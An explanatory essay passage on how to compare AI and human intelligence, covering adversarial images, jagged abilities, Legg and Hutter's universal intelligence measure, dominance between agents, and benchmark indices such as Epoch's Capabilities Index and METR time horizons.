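Some of the machines' advantages are differences of degree. They read faster than we do, have read far more, and can keep more text in view. A company can also make as many copies of a trained model as its computers can run. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*, reports that the claimed proof ran to more than 250,000 pages. A mathematician reading thirty pages a day would need about 23 years to finish it. We can get some idea of these advantages by imagining people with more time and more colleagues. Bostrom's first two forms of superintelligence, speed and large numbers of minds, are also differences of degree.

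Differences of kind are harder to imagine than differences of degree. People and models can differ in which cases count as similar. People often find a puzzle easier in pictures than in symbols, but Haznitrama and colleagues found the reverse in models. People and models can also make different errors. For example, language models have invented court cases, which lawyers rarely do. The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) call such unfamiliar mixtures of ability and inability "strange intelligence" in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*.

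Language models learn from far more language than children do. Researchers who study language learning estimate that a child hears at most about 100 million words by the age of 13. Meta trained its Llama 3 models, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion word fragments, more than 100,000 times as much. A gap that large suggests that models and children differ in how they learn, not only in how much data they need. But the comparison counts only words. Children also learn by looking, touching and being corrected, and they start with whatever evolution gave them, which Chollet would count as priors.

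If machines were only faster than people, we could predict what they would do by asking what people would do with more time. That method is unreliable if machines also group cases differently, because a machine may then classify every example we try as we would and still classify the next one differently.

### Adversarial images

The clearest example is in image recognition, where a change too slight for people to notice can make a neural network misclassify a picture. Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed this in 2013. In the best-known case, published a year later, a network classified a picture as a panda with 57.7% confidence. Researchers then added a faint pattern that looked like static, and although people still see the same panda, the network classified the new picture as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

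Many readers took this as proof that the network had never learned what a panda looks like. On this "brittle-failure" reading, the network had found a shallow trick that worked on ordinary photographs but failed when the image changed slightly.

In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues offered another explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. Suppose a network has to tell dogs (y = +1) from cats (y = −1). A feature, f, is any number that the network computes from an image x, and δ is a change too small to notice. Then:

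f is useful if the average of y × f(x) is above zero

f is robustly useful if the average of the lowest y × f(x + δ) is above zero

The second line takes the worst small change for each image. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the shape of the ears gives an average of 1.0 and that no invisible change can lower it by more than 0.1. Its worst case is 0.9, so it is robustly useful. A faint texture in the fur might average only 0.2, and an invisible change might lower it by 0.5. Its worst case is then −0.3, which points to the wrong animal. But the texture is still evidence on ordinary photographs, so rewarding a network only for accuracy encourages it to use the texture.

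Ilyas and colleagues tested whether photographs contain patterns that people can't see but that networks can use to classify them. They took small photographs in ten categories, chose a new category at random for each, and altered the photograph invisibly until a network classified it as the new category. They then relabelled it to match, so a picture of a dog might be labelled "cat". To a person, most of the labels were wrong. The researchers trained a new network on only these pictures and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels. It classified 63.3% correctly, compared with the 10% expected from guessing.

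The new network had learned to recognise real cats from pictures that, to us, mostly showed other things, so the invisible patterns in those pictures must carry real information about cats. On this account, the original network was working properly when it labelled a picture a gibbon, because someone had added patterns that people can't see but that are normally evidence of a gibbon.

The brittle-failure reading still fits some cases. Preetum Nakkiran replied by constructing altered images that fooled one network, but a new network trained on them learned nothing useful, so the images seem to have exploited a defect in the first network. A pattern that predicts the label in one collection of photographs can also stop predicting it when the photographs come from a different camera. And a network that misreads stop signs may still be unsafe to rely on, even if the feature that fooled it usually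 predicts the right label.

The experiment undermines the inference that a network has learned nothing real if it makes a mistake no person would make. The network and the person both learned from the photographs, but they learned to attend to different features, and they can agree on thousands of ordinary pictures without anyone noticing the difference. This difference is one of kind in the sense above, and greater accuracy on ordinary photographs need not remove it, because the features people can't see are part of what makes the network accurate.

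### Comparing unlike minds fairly

Linguists distinguish competence, what a speaker knows, from performance, what the speaker says on a given occasion. A drunk person may speak ungrammatically without having forgotten any grammar. In 2020 the psychologist Chaz Firestone argued that comparisons between people and machines need the same distinction, because a difference in scores may come from the test conditions rather than a difference in ability.

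Firestone recommended giving machines human limits, giving people the machine's limits, or designing a different task for each that measures the same ability. Adversarial images, for example, rarely fool people who can look at them for as long as they like. But when Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues showed people altered pictures for less than a tenth of a second, some of the changes that fooled networks made people err more often too. Networks were also at a disadvantage in many of the original tests because they had to choose a label from a list, whereas a person who sees black and yellow stripes can say that they look like a school bus but aren't one. When Firestone and Zhenglong Zhou asked people to guess which label a machine had chosen for such images, most did better than chance.

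*FriendBench* (2026) tests how well people and models judge whether two people in a recording already know each other. It separates competence from answering habits by reporting both how well each judge told friends from strangers and how far it leaned towards one answer. Models leaned towards "strangers", although strangers were no more common than friends in the test. This habit lowers a score, but a developer could probably correct it. Another difference looks more like one of competence. People did better when they could see the pair as well as hear them, but the top models scored 66.7% either way.

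We also tend to compare machines with people at their best. The philosopher Cameron Buckner coined the term "anthropofabulation" in 2013 for judging animals by a human standard that people don't meet, and has since made the same complaint about judgements of AI. For example, critics fault language models for inventing explanations of their own answers, but people do this too. In a 1977 paper, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who chose between identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers tended to take the pair on the right, and then said they had chosen it for its quality.

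Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf (2024) describe two ways of judging language models unfairly. One is to assume that a failure always shows a lack of competence. Earlier researchers had found that models did worse than people on sentences with nested clauses, but only the people had received training for the test. When Andrew Lampinen put a few worked examples in the prompt, a large model did better than the people had. The other mistake is to dismiss a success because the model used an unfamiliar method.

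Both warnings are fair, but they could be used to excuse any failure, so the excuse has to be tested. If a model has the ability, some reasonable change of conditions should bring it out, as a few examples did in Lampinen's work and as keeping the model's reasoning did on ARC-AGI-3. If no change helps, we should eventually stop attributing the failure to the conditions.

Successes need the same scrutiny. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes AI as "alien intelligence" and sets out six principles for assessing machine cognition. Her approach borrows from psychologists who study babies and animals, and who can't ask their subjects what they were thinking. The discussion includes the case of Clever Hans, a horse who seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof in the early 1900s. Hans failed when the psychologist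 Oskar Pfungst tested him with questions whose answers the questioner didn't know, because he had been watching people's faces and posture for the moment to stop. Su and colleagues used a similar control when they discarded questions that a model could answer without seeing the picture.

### Is the profile becoming more even?

This unevenness is called jaggedness, and people disagree about whether it will last. Some expect the gaps to be temporary, and think models will overcome their trouble with counting eggs as they did their trouble with arithmetic. Others expect the gaps to last because they come from how people build and train these systems. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, expect jaggedness to endure, but they allow that a sufficiently advanced system might teach itself whatever it lacked.

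The longest run of data comes from *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues, 2026). The researchers wrote harder versions of tasks from the Wechsler scale and gave them to six Gemini models. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from three of the models on six of the nine tests. The last row covers all nine.

| Test | Gemini 1.5 Flash (2024) | Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) |
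|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 95.7 | 97.8 | 99.5 |
| Putting digits in order | 61.1 | 100 | 100 |
| Algebra puzzles in words | 46.2 | 89.7 | 97.4 |
| Algebra puzzles in pictures | 30.8 | 69.2 | 97.4 |
| Completing patterns | 28.9 | 62.2 | 80.0 |
| Spotting what is missing from a picture | 53.1 | 63.3 | 79.6 |
| **Gap between best and worst** | **66.8** | **37.8** | **20.4** |

Galatzer-Levy and colleagues emphasise what hasn't changed. They write that the models' ability to organise what they see "remained largely stagnant", and suspect that the architecture favours language. Their own figures are kinder to the other view. The picture version of the algebra puzzles lagged behind the verbal version for two years and then caught up completely. Spotting what is missing was stagnant until 2025, but it has since risen by 16 points. (With only 49 pictures in that test, the exact size of the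 rise is uncertain.)

In March 2025 Salesforce published a test of questions that schoolchildren can answer, and used it to compare OpenAI's best models from GPT-4 onwards. Scores rose by about 30% with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Salesforce suggested that these models could check their own work, and that this might be making AI's abilities less jagged.

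But a shrinking gap may also be an artifact of the tests. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored above 97% on seven of the nine tests, where the maximum is 100%. Once scores for the strong abilities reach the maximum, the measured gap has to shrink as the weak abilities improve, no matter how much the strong ones have actually improved.

The same thing happens in a worked example that Morris and colleagues give. They measure how far a model is from the human average on each task, in human standard deviations:

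distance = (model's score − human average) ÷ human standard deviation

The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of a model's distances from the human average across tasks, with each distance measured in human standard deviations. For two tasks, this is half the difference between the distances. On a 15-question mathematics exam, people averaged 6.24 with a standard deviation of 3.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.2, which is 1.99 standard deviations above the human average. On the first ARC puzzles, it scored 1.02 standard deviations below the human average, so its index is half of 3.01, or about 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro was above the human average on both tasks, by 2.29 and 0.47 standard deviations, which gives it a lower index of 0.91.

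A perfect score on that exam would be only 2.50 standard deviations above the human average, so the index's maximum is too low, as is that of Hendrycks and colleagues' AGI score. Morris and colleagues also suggest capping every distance at about 3 so that extreme results don't dominate the index. That is sensible for a summary statistic, but it hides differences between scores above the cap, the part of the profile relevant to superintelligence.

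New tests are biased toward showing weaknesses. Test-makers look for tasks that models can't do and drop questions that models have mastered, so each new test shows a weakness even if weaknesses are becoming rarer. Fixed sets of tasks that people find easy avoid this problem, and on those, models' weak abilities have been catching up since 2023. But nobody has a scale for comparing models' lead over humans in mathematics with their lead in other areas, so their abilities could be growing more uneven overall even as the weakest ones improve.

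Whether a machine is superintelligent in Bostrom's sense depends more on its weakest abilities than on how even its abilities are. A machine that was slightly better than us at counting eggs and far better at mathematics would have extremely uneven abilities, but it would still outperform us at everything if its other abilities also exceeded ours. If some of the gaps in machine abilities persist, there may never be a machine that outperforms us at everything, but a machine doesn't need to do so to be dangerous.

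## Can any machine be ranked on one scale of intelligence?

Suppose a machine is far better than people at mathematics but worse at counting eggs. To say whether it is more intelligent than us overall, we have to decide how much weight to give each ability. People who hold the single-scale view think we can rank all minds, at least roughly, from less to more intelligent, but few explain how the ranking would work. Legg and Hutter do, and their measure is the most serious attempt so far to put people, animals and every possible machine on one scale.

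### Universal intelligence

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turn this definition into a formula. They describe every task as an exchange in which the agent acts and the environment sends back an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. In one example, the agent guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show and wins a dollar if it is right. The best guess is always one if the coins are fair, but a good agent will notice if they are biased and change its guess. Almost any game, exam or job fits this pattern, because we can choose what the environment rewards.

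The formula is:

universal intelligence of π = the sum, over all environments μ, of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

π is the agent, defined as the rule by which it chooses an action given everything that has happened so far. Each μ is an environment, and the sum covers the infinitely many environments that a computer could simulate. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, which Legg and Hutter limit to 1. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it. Most irregular strings of that length have no description much shorter than themselves.

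The term 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit needed to describe an environment halves its weight, so one that takes 10 bits counts 1,024 times as much as one that takes 20. Some environments have to count more than others, because equal weights on an infinite list would add up to infinity. Legg and Hutter favour the simple ones because of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. For example, if an IQ test asks what comes after 2, 4, 6, 8, the correct answer is 10. A more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58, but that answer would be marked wrong.

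The measure gives sensible scores in easy cases. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores very low, because chess is a single, fairly complex environment and Deep Blue is useless in nearly all the others. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have worked would score higher, because it can exploit simple patterns in almost any environment. Legg and Hutter don't know how people would score. They wonder whether we would do much better than some learning programs, because much of the human brain is specialised for handling information from our own senses. If we wouldn't, a machine could outscore us and still be unable to do most of what we do.

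AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had devised earlier, gets the highest possible score. It starts by treating every computable environment as possible, and simpler ones as more likely. As observations come in, it lowers the probability of the environments that fit them badly. It then calculates the expected reward of each possible course of action across every possible future, and takes the first step of the best one.

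Nobody can build AIXI, because finding the shortest program that describes something requires knowing what every shorter program does, and some of those programs run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell which programs will stop. For the same reason, no computer can calculate an agent's universal intelligence exactly.

Legg and Hutter answer that a definition doesn't have to be a test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no significant regularity, even though no set of checks could rule out every regularity. This is a fair reply. An approximate test might still be useful, although Legg and Veness (2011) warn in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that building a practical one "is not straightforward". But an approximation needs a definite quantity to approximate, and the measure may not define one, because its weights depend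 on a choice that the formula leaves open.

### Google DeepMind's account of superintelligence

The measure is still influential. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Legg and Hutter wrote with twelve others, uses it to support a picture of intelligence as a continuum with AIXI at the top, though it doesn't use the score literally. The report places AGI, defined as matching the median human on most cognitive tasks, somewhere along the continuum, and artificial superintelligence (ASI) a good deal further up. On this picture, the exact thresholds don't matter much as long as the two are far apart.

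Genewein and colleagues also set a higher bar for superintelligence than Bostrom does. An ASI has to outperform large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. They imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem using the technology of 2010. An ASI would reliably do better than this group in a tenth of the time or less. The experts are limited to 2010 technology so that they can't build an ASI and hand it the problem. A machine that only equalled the best human experts at everything would fall between AGI and ASI on these definitions.

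This definition fills two gaps in Good's and Bostrom's by comparing the machine with organisations rather than individuals, and by giving a rough unit, years of expert work, for how far ahead the machine has to be. The unit works well for problems on which extra people help, such as developing a vaccine. It works poorly for tasks such as judging from a recording whether two speakers are friends, because ten thousand people would not be much better at this than twenty.

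The definition does not use the Legg-Hutter score. A machine that beats groups of experts at virtually everything is ahead of them on almost any weighting of the tasks. The score is used only to support the idea of a continuum, and the support is weak because any weighted average of an agent's results is a single number. Different weights would produce a different continuum, with the same machines in a different order. Genewein and colleagues also expect that real systems may improve unevenly.

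A high position on the universal scale may also have little to do with how an agent would perform in the real world. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) argues that you would rather ride in a self-driving car operated by Google's system than in one operated by AIXI, because Google's system starts out knowing a good deal about driving and AIXI doesn't. AIXI would do better in environments that have nothing to do with driving, and there are far more of those. Genewein and colleagues accept that a large trained model might beat AIXI on any particular set of benchmarks. They think it is fairer to compare AIXI with the method that trained the model, since AIXI is a way of learning rather than a finished product.

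### How the choice of weights changes the ranking

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Suppose there are only two environments. Agent A is a specialist that scores 0.9 in the first and 0.2 in the second, while agent B scores 0.6 in both. In one programming language, the first environment takes 3 bits to describe and the second takes 5, so their weights are 1/8 and 1/32. Scaled to add up to 1, these become 0.8 and 0.2. Then:

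A's score = (0.8 × 0.9) + (0.2 × 0.2) = 0.76

B's score = (0.8 × 0.6) + (0.2 × 0.6) = 0.60

If another language describes the second environment in 3 bits and the first in 5, the weights swap. B's score stays at 0.60 and A's falls to 0.34, so B now ranks as more intelligent, although neither agent has changed. A ranks higher only if the first environment has more than four-sevenths of the weight, or about 57%.

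Legg and Hutter rely on a well-known theorem to limit this problem. A program called an interpreter lets any general-purpose language run programs written in any other, so switching languages never lengthens the shortest description by more than the interpreter's length. This fixed addition hardly matters when measuring the complexity of a very long string. But each added bit halves an environment's weight, so even a 20-bit interpreter could change a weight by a factor of about a million.

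Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how much an agent's score on Hutter's own measure can depend on the choice of language. They describe this as choosing a reference machine, an idealised computer, which amounts to the same thing. They proved that any agent a computer could run, including one that does nothing, scores very close to the maximum on some reference machine. They also proved that on some reference machine AIXI scores close to zero while other agents score close to 1.

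The proof about AIXI starts from the first action AIXI takes. We can describe an environment in which that action leads to no reward forever, and any other first action leads to full reward forever. We can then choose a reference machine on which this environment has such a short description that it carries 99% of the weight. AIXI now scores at most 0.01, and any agent that begins differently scores at least 0.99. Another version of AIXI, designed around the new reference machine, would score highest, but this means that which agent is "most intelligent" depends on the reference machine.

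To prove the result about the agent that does nothing, Leike and Hutter choose a reference machine that gives a high initial probability to an environment where doing anything at all leads to permanent misery. An AIXI based on this machine does nothing as long as it expects some small reward for that, so it never learns that acting is safe. This AIXI is the most intelligent agent by the machine's standard, and an agent that always does nothing gets almost the same score because it behaves almost identically.

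Nobody would choose these reference machines in practice, and Leike and Hutter agree that they are unnatural, but nobody has managed to define a natural one. In 2010 Markus Müller tried to rank reference machines by how easily they simulate one another, but the calculation had no stable answer. Requiring that a machine need only a short interpreter to run programs from some standard machine doesn't solve the problem, because we would still have to choose the standard.

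The theorem shows that we can't choose the weights by mathematics alone, but it covers only the worst case. Switching between ordinary programming languages probably wouldn't change whether a general learner ranks as more intelligent than Deep Blue, though it could reverse the order of two agents as uneven as A and B. Genewein and colleagues concede that in practice the choice of language "may have impact beyond a theoretical nuisance".

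### Are simple environments more likely?

The other support for the weights is Occam's razor. In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, the economists Dominitz and Manski (2025) object that people mean very different things by "simple", and that intelligent machines might disagree about it too. They also know of no serious reason to believe that simple environments are more likely to be real than complex ones. Simple particles make up galaxies, and individual people make up firms and nations, so simple and complex things are both common. Machine learning researchers have good reasons to prefer simple hypotheses, such as saving computation and avoiding rules that fit old data but fail on new data, but those reasons don't require the truth to be simple.

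A defender of the measure could correctly reply that part of the weighting needs no view about the world. If infinitely many weights add up to a finite total, they have to shrink towards zero, so nearly all enormously complex environments must have almost no weight. But this doesn't settle the weights of any particular few environments, so chess, childcare and running a laboratory could still be ranked in any order by weight.

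The defender could also say that the weights are part of the definition of "intelligence" rather than predictions about the world. But then someone has to choose them, and the choice reflects that person's view of which abilities matter. The measure would lose one of its main attractions, since Legg and Hutter offer universal intelligence as an unbiased alternative to IQ tests. They complain that the mix of questions in an IQ test reflects its designers' culture and values.

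A weighted average is only one way to combine results. Dominitz and Manski point out that the Legg-Hutter formula has the same form as a standard rule for decisions under uncertainty, which is to choose the option with the best average outcome. Another standard rule is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. By that rule B beats A in either language, because B's worst score is 0.6 and A's is 0.2. Decision theorists have never agreed on a best rule, but they do agree that you should reject any option that another dominates.

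### Familiar and strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel think we should give up the single scale. They define intelligence, much as Legg and Hutter do, as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. But there are a great many possible goals and environments, and they argue that any way of listing and weighing them would be arbitrary. If one way gives a system an intelligence of 3.56, there will always be another that is about as plausible and gives a very different number.

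They also think we flatter ourselves by testing everyone on tasks that suit us. Our plans would fail almost at once in the deep sea or in interstellar space, and we can't communicate with dolphins by echolocation. Concluding that a self-driving car lacks intelligence because it can't play chess is as unfair as a dolphin looking down on us for being bad at dolphin tasks. They accept, however, that chess programs and self-driving cars are narrower than people "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness". This concedes a lot, because if almost every plausible measure gives the same ranking of two minds, we can rank them without deciding which measure is right.

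Chilson and Schwitzgebel propose comparing minds with ours instead of ranking them. A mind has familiar intelligence to the extent that it thinks like us. It is outwardly familiar if it behaves as we do on tasks that need intelligence, and inwardly familiar if it uses the same mechanisms. A dog's intelligence is more familiar than an octopus's. AI, their example of strange intelligence, is less like us than either, because dogs and octopuses share our need to find food and get around.

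In *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, the philosopher Susan Schneider (2026) uses the term "savant systems" for AI that is far beyond people in some respects and well below them in others, and she includes today's language models. Because these models already surpass us in some ways, developers would have to make them worse at those things to produce a machine that matched an ordinary person. Many people expect such a machine to appear before superintelligence does, and Schneider warns that they may be caught off guard.

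Kevin Kelly, a technology writer, made part of this case earlier in The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*. He argued that a ladder of intelligence is as mythical as a ladder of evolution. Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence, and a squirrel remembers where it buried thousands of acorns, which no person could do. Kelly concluded that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase.

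In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014), a review of Bostrom's book, the computer scientist Ernest Davis complained that Bostrom writes equations for intelligence as if it were a one-dimensional quantity. Davis expected Bostrom to call this harmless, but thought that important parts of the argument became much weaker without the simplification. Processing speed and memory size are quantities, but nobody knows how much intelligence an increase in either would bring.

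Chilson and Schwitzgebel predict that savant systems are much more likely than a superintelligence that outperforms us in virtually every intellectual task. As long as AI's architecture differs from ours, they say, we will probably keep some strengths. This doesn't follow from what they have shown. A different design is a reason to expect a different pattern of strengths, but not much of a reason to expect that humans and AI will each be better at something. An electronic calculator works nothing like an abacus, for example, yet it is better at every kind of arithmetic.

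### Superintelligence without a scale

The best-known defenders of the argument for superintelligence agree with much of this criticism. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligence would probably kill us all. In an online supplement, *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, they say that intelligence is not a simple scalar (a quantity that a single number can express) and that their case doesn't need it to be. They argue that a machine could have many limitations and still be far beyond us, just as we have limitations and are still far beyond chimpanzees.

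The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where both of them work, had replied to Davis in much the same way. MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* points out that Bostrom himself suggests replacing the single quantity with a multidimensional ability profile. Bostrom also remarks in his book that if we learned that a future AI had an IQ of 6,455, we would have no idea what it could do.

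MIRI defends loose language with the example of an imaginary Sumerian merchant who, soon after the invention of writing, predicts that it will make "society's knowledge level" rise faster and faster. Knowledge isn't one quantity, and the merchant couldn't have said which kinds would grow most, but the prediction would have been a good one, so a rough quantity can be useful. But the merchant was right because different kinds of knowledge help each other grow. To talk about AI's "intelligence level" in the same way, we need evidence that its abilities also tend to rise together.

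Dominance is a more exact way to compare agents without a single scale. Another agent, C, scores 0.95 in the first environment and 0.7 in the second.

| Agent | First environment | Second environment | Total with weights 0.8 and 0.2 | Total with weights 0.2 and 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.76 | 0.34 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.75 |

C beats A and B in both environments, so it comes first whatever the weights are. Its total does depend on the weights, so Model X and Model Y would give it different numbers, but both would rank it as the most intelligent of the three. Good's and Bostrom's definitions can do without an overall score for the same reason.

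The same numbers support Schneider's warning. Suppose B is a person and A is an AI system that steadily improves until it performs like C. At first the system is better than the person in one environment and worse in the other, and later it is better in both. It is never at human level in both, because it was already far ahead in the first environment when it started.

Defining superintelligence by dominance avoids the problem of weights, but it still needs a list of domains. Leike and Hutter proved that if we include every computable environment, no agent dominates any other. If two agents behave differently, there is a first situation in which they make different choices, and whichever choice we pick, some environment rewards it forever and punishes the other. A superintelligence therefore wouldn't dominate a toddler, because some environments reward exactly what the toddler would do. We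 can reasonably leave such environments out because nobody cares about them, but then we are choosing the domains by what people care about, as Bostrom's phrase "of interest" already implies.

We also have to decide how finely to divide the domains. If mathematics is a single domain, we have to weigh algebra against geometry before we can say who is better at it, so we face the same problem on a smaller scale. If we divide mathematics into thousands of separate skills, a single exception is enough to rule out dominance. Suppose a machine has a 99% chance of being ahead of us in each of 100 domains, and the chances are independent. The chance that it is ahead in all of them is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%. If the machine's abilities tend to rise together, the chance is higher. Bostrom's "virtually all" allows for some exceptions, but it matters which ones they are, because being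 unable to form new memories is a much greater limitation than being unable to tell jokes.

Each domain also needs its own measure. We can count wins in chess, but in many other domains even experts can't agree on who has given the better answer. Dominitz and Manski give the example of missing data. Suppose 60% of people answer a survey question and half of them, or 30% of everyone, say yes. The 40% who didn't answer might all have said no or all have said yes, so the true figure could be anywhere from 30% to 70%. A bigger survey with the same response rate wouldn't narrow that range. That would take a different kind of data or an assumption about the people who didn't answer, and researchers disagree about which assumptions are believable.

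Medicine has a similar problem, because nobody can observe how a patient who took one drug would have done on another. Dominitz and Manski doubt that the current approach to AI will produce machines that handle such problems better than people do. They may be wrong, but if a machine's estimate differed from an expert's, we might have no way to tell which was closer to the truth. Good experiments can settle some of these disputes, but disputes in politics and business are much harder to settle because nobody can rerun events with a different decision.

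Finally, we need a reason to expect that machines with such uneven abilities will dominate. Kelly argues the opposite: engineers can't optimise everything at once, so a machine that does everything will lose to specialised machines at each task. Two centuries after the Industrial Revolution, machines as a group can beat us at physical feats such as running and lifting, but no single machine beats the average person at everything.

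The trade-off is real, but people face it too. A superintelligence would have to outperform humans, not every specialised machine, and humans are also generalists, with brains that run on about 20 watts. Software is much easier to combine than machinery. Nobody can build a useful cross between a crane and a racing car, but one computer can store many programs and run whichever suits the task. A system that could always tell whether to use A or B would score 0.9 in the first environment and 0.6 in the second, so it would dominate both A and B. But combining programs this way can't help with a task that no existing program does well, or with one that needs several abilities working closely together.

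So there is no general reason why a machine couldn't dominate us, but nothing guarantees that one will. Even MIRI expects advanced AI to specialise. It suggests that a self-improving system would learn electrical engineering before impressionist painting, because engineering is useful for almost any goal. Such a system might never learn to paint, in which case it would fail a strict test of dominance.

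These authors worry about a machine that is far ahead in particular abilities, such as strategy, manipulating people, hacking and scientific research. Their argument doesn't depend on how well it paints or counts eggs. But they chose those abilities based on a theory of what gives a machine power over people, not on the meaning of "intelligence". Because the list is so short, each gap matters more. For example, a machine that planned brilliantly but couldn't learn from yesterday's mistakes would be much easier to stop.

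## What do current measures of overall AI capability show?

A single score can summarise performance on many tasks well if those who do better at one task also tend to do better at others. People show this pattern, so psychologists can summarise many test scores with a general factor. The pattern seems even stronger in language models, but they may improve at everything together for reasons that have little to do with a shared ability.

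### A general factor among language models

In 2023 David Ilić ran a factor analysis on two public leaderboards, one of 1,232 language models and one of 88. One factor accounted for 85% of the variation in scores, compared with roughly 40% to 50% in people. A year later Ilić and the psychologist Gilles Gignac analysed 591 models and 12 tests of reasoning, knowledge, reading and mathematics. Models that did well on one test again tended to do well on the rest, though the knowledge and reading tests also shared a smaller factor.

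Correlated scores on different tests do not by themselves show that language models have something like general intelligence. If we tested every pupil in a school, from age five to eighteen, on vocabulary, sprinting and long division, the scores would correlate strongly because older pupils are better at all three. That correlation would not show that sprinting and long division draw on one ability.

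Larger AI models usually learn from more text, which includes more law and more chemistry. Even if a model learned the two subjects separately, its scores in both would rise with the amount of text. Companies also take much of their training text from the same websites, so their models tend to know the same things and differ mainly in how well they have learned them.

In Ilić's 2023 data, model size accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in scores on the general factor (the correlation was 0.49, and 0.49² = 0.24). Some of the rest probably comes from the amount and quality of the training text, and some may come from a real common ability. Factor analysis can't separate these causes, just as it can't show which theory of g in people is right. Ilić and Gignac left open whether the factor they found reflects intelligence or only achievement.

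For some purposes the cause doesn't matter. If more text and computing power improve everything, a company that adds both can expect its next model to be better at nearly everything. But the pattern may change when companies change how they train models. In November 2025 Greg Burnham, of the research group Epoch AI, removed the general component from models' benchmark scores and examined what remained. The next largest pattern, which he called "Claudiness", distinguished Anthropic's Claude models as good at long tasks with software tools but weaker at vision and mathematics.

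### The Epoch Capabilities Index

No single benchmark can track progress for long. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam where guessing scores 25%, GPT-2 scored 32.4% and GPT-4 scored 86.4%. GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025, and companies have since stopped reporting the score. The newsletter Understanding AI explains that about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so no model can score much above 93% without cheating.

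In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho and colleagues describe a way to join many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI uses it to publish the Epoch Capabilities Index. The formula is:

expected score of model m on benchmark b = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply the benchmark separates stronger models from weaker ones. The S-shaped curve σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. A computer finds the values of C, D and α that best fit all known results. Two models that were never tested on the same benchmark can still be compared if other models were tested on both of their benchmarks.

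Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and an α of 0.1. A model with a capability of 150 should get 50% of the questions right. Models at 160, 170 and 180 should get 73%, 88% and 95%. These equal 10-point steps on the index add 23, 15 and 7 percentage points to the score.

The zero and the unit of the index are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets them by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. If it subtracted 100 from every capability and every difficulty, C − D would stay the same, and so would every prediction. GPT-5 would then score 50 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 30, so GPT-5's lead would grow from 15% to 67% without any change in either model. Epoch AI has already changed the unit. GPT-5 was about 0.6 units ahead of GPT-4.5 in the first version of the index and is now about 12 points ahead.

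Statisticians call this an interval scale, which means we can compare the gaps between scores but not the ratios of the scores. For example, 20°C isn't twice as hot as 10°C, since the same two temperatures are 68°F and 50°F. For the same reason, "twice as intelligent" has no meaning on the index.

Even the gaps between scores depend on the choice of curve. Ho and colleagues chose σ because it is standard for this kind of model, but a different S-shaped curve could fit the results about as well, and it would widen some gaps and narrow others. The order of the models would hardly change, so the index is more reliable for ranking models than for measuring the gaps between them. The ranking is still uncertain at the top. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7, but the margin of error on each is about three points, so either could be the better model. Both are clearly ahead of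 GPT-4, which scored 126.2.

The index has also been useful for forecasting over short periods. The best score rose by about 6 points a year before the first reasoning models and by about 14 points a year afterwards. Adding 14 points a year to GPT-5's score gives 161.7 for June 2026, when Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5. Epoch AI used both models to calculate the trend, so this isn't a fair test. Extending the earlier trend from GPT-4 would have given only 145.6 for that month, which is about 17 points too low, or more than a year's progress at the newer rate.

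The overall trend can also hide when individual companies sped up. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, points out that the 2024 speed-up happened at OpenAI, which then held the top score for a while. Anthropic's rate of improvement also roughly doubled, but not until late 2025. If each company speeds up once, when it adopts large-scale training in reasoning, we shouldn't expect the overall rate to keep doubling.

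### Time horizons

METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do, measures them in human working time. It asks skilled people to do software tasks, records how long their successful attempts take, and gives the same tasks to AI. It then fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

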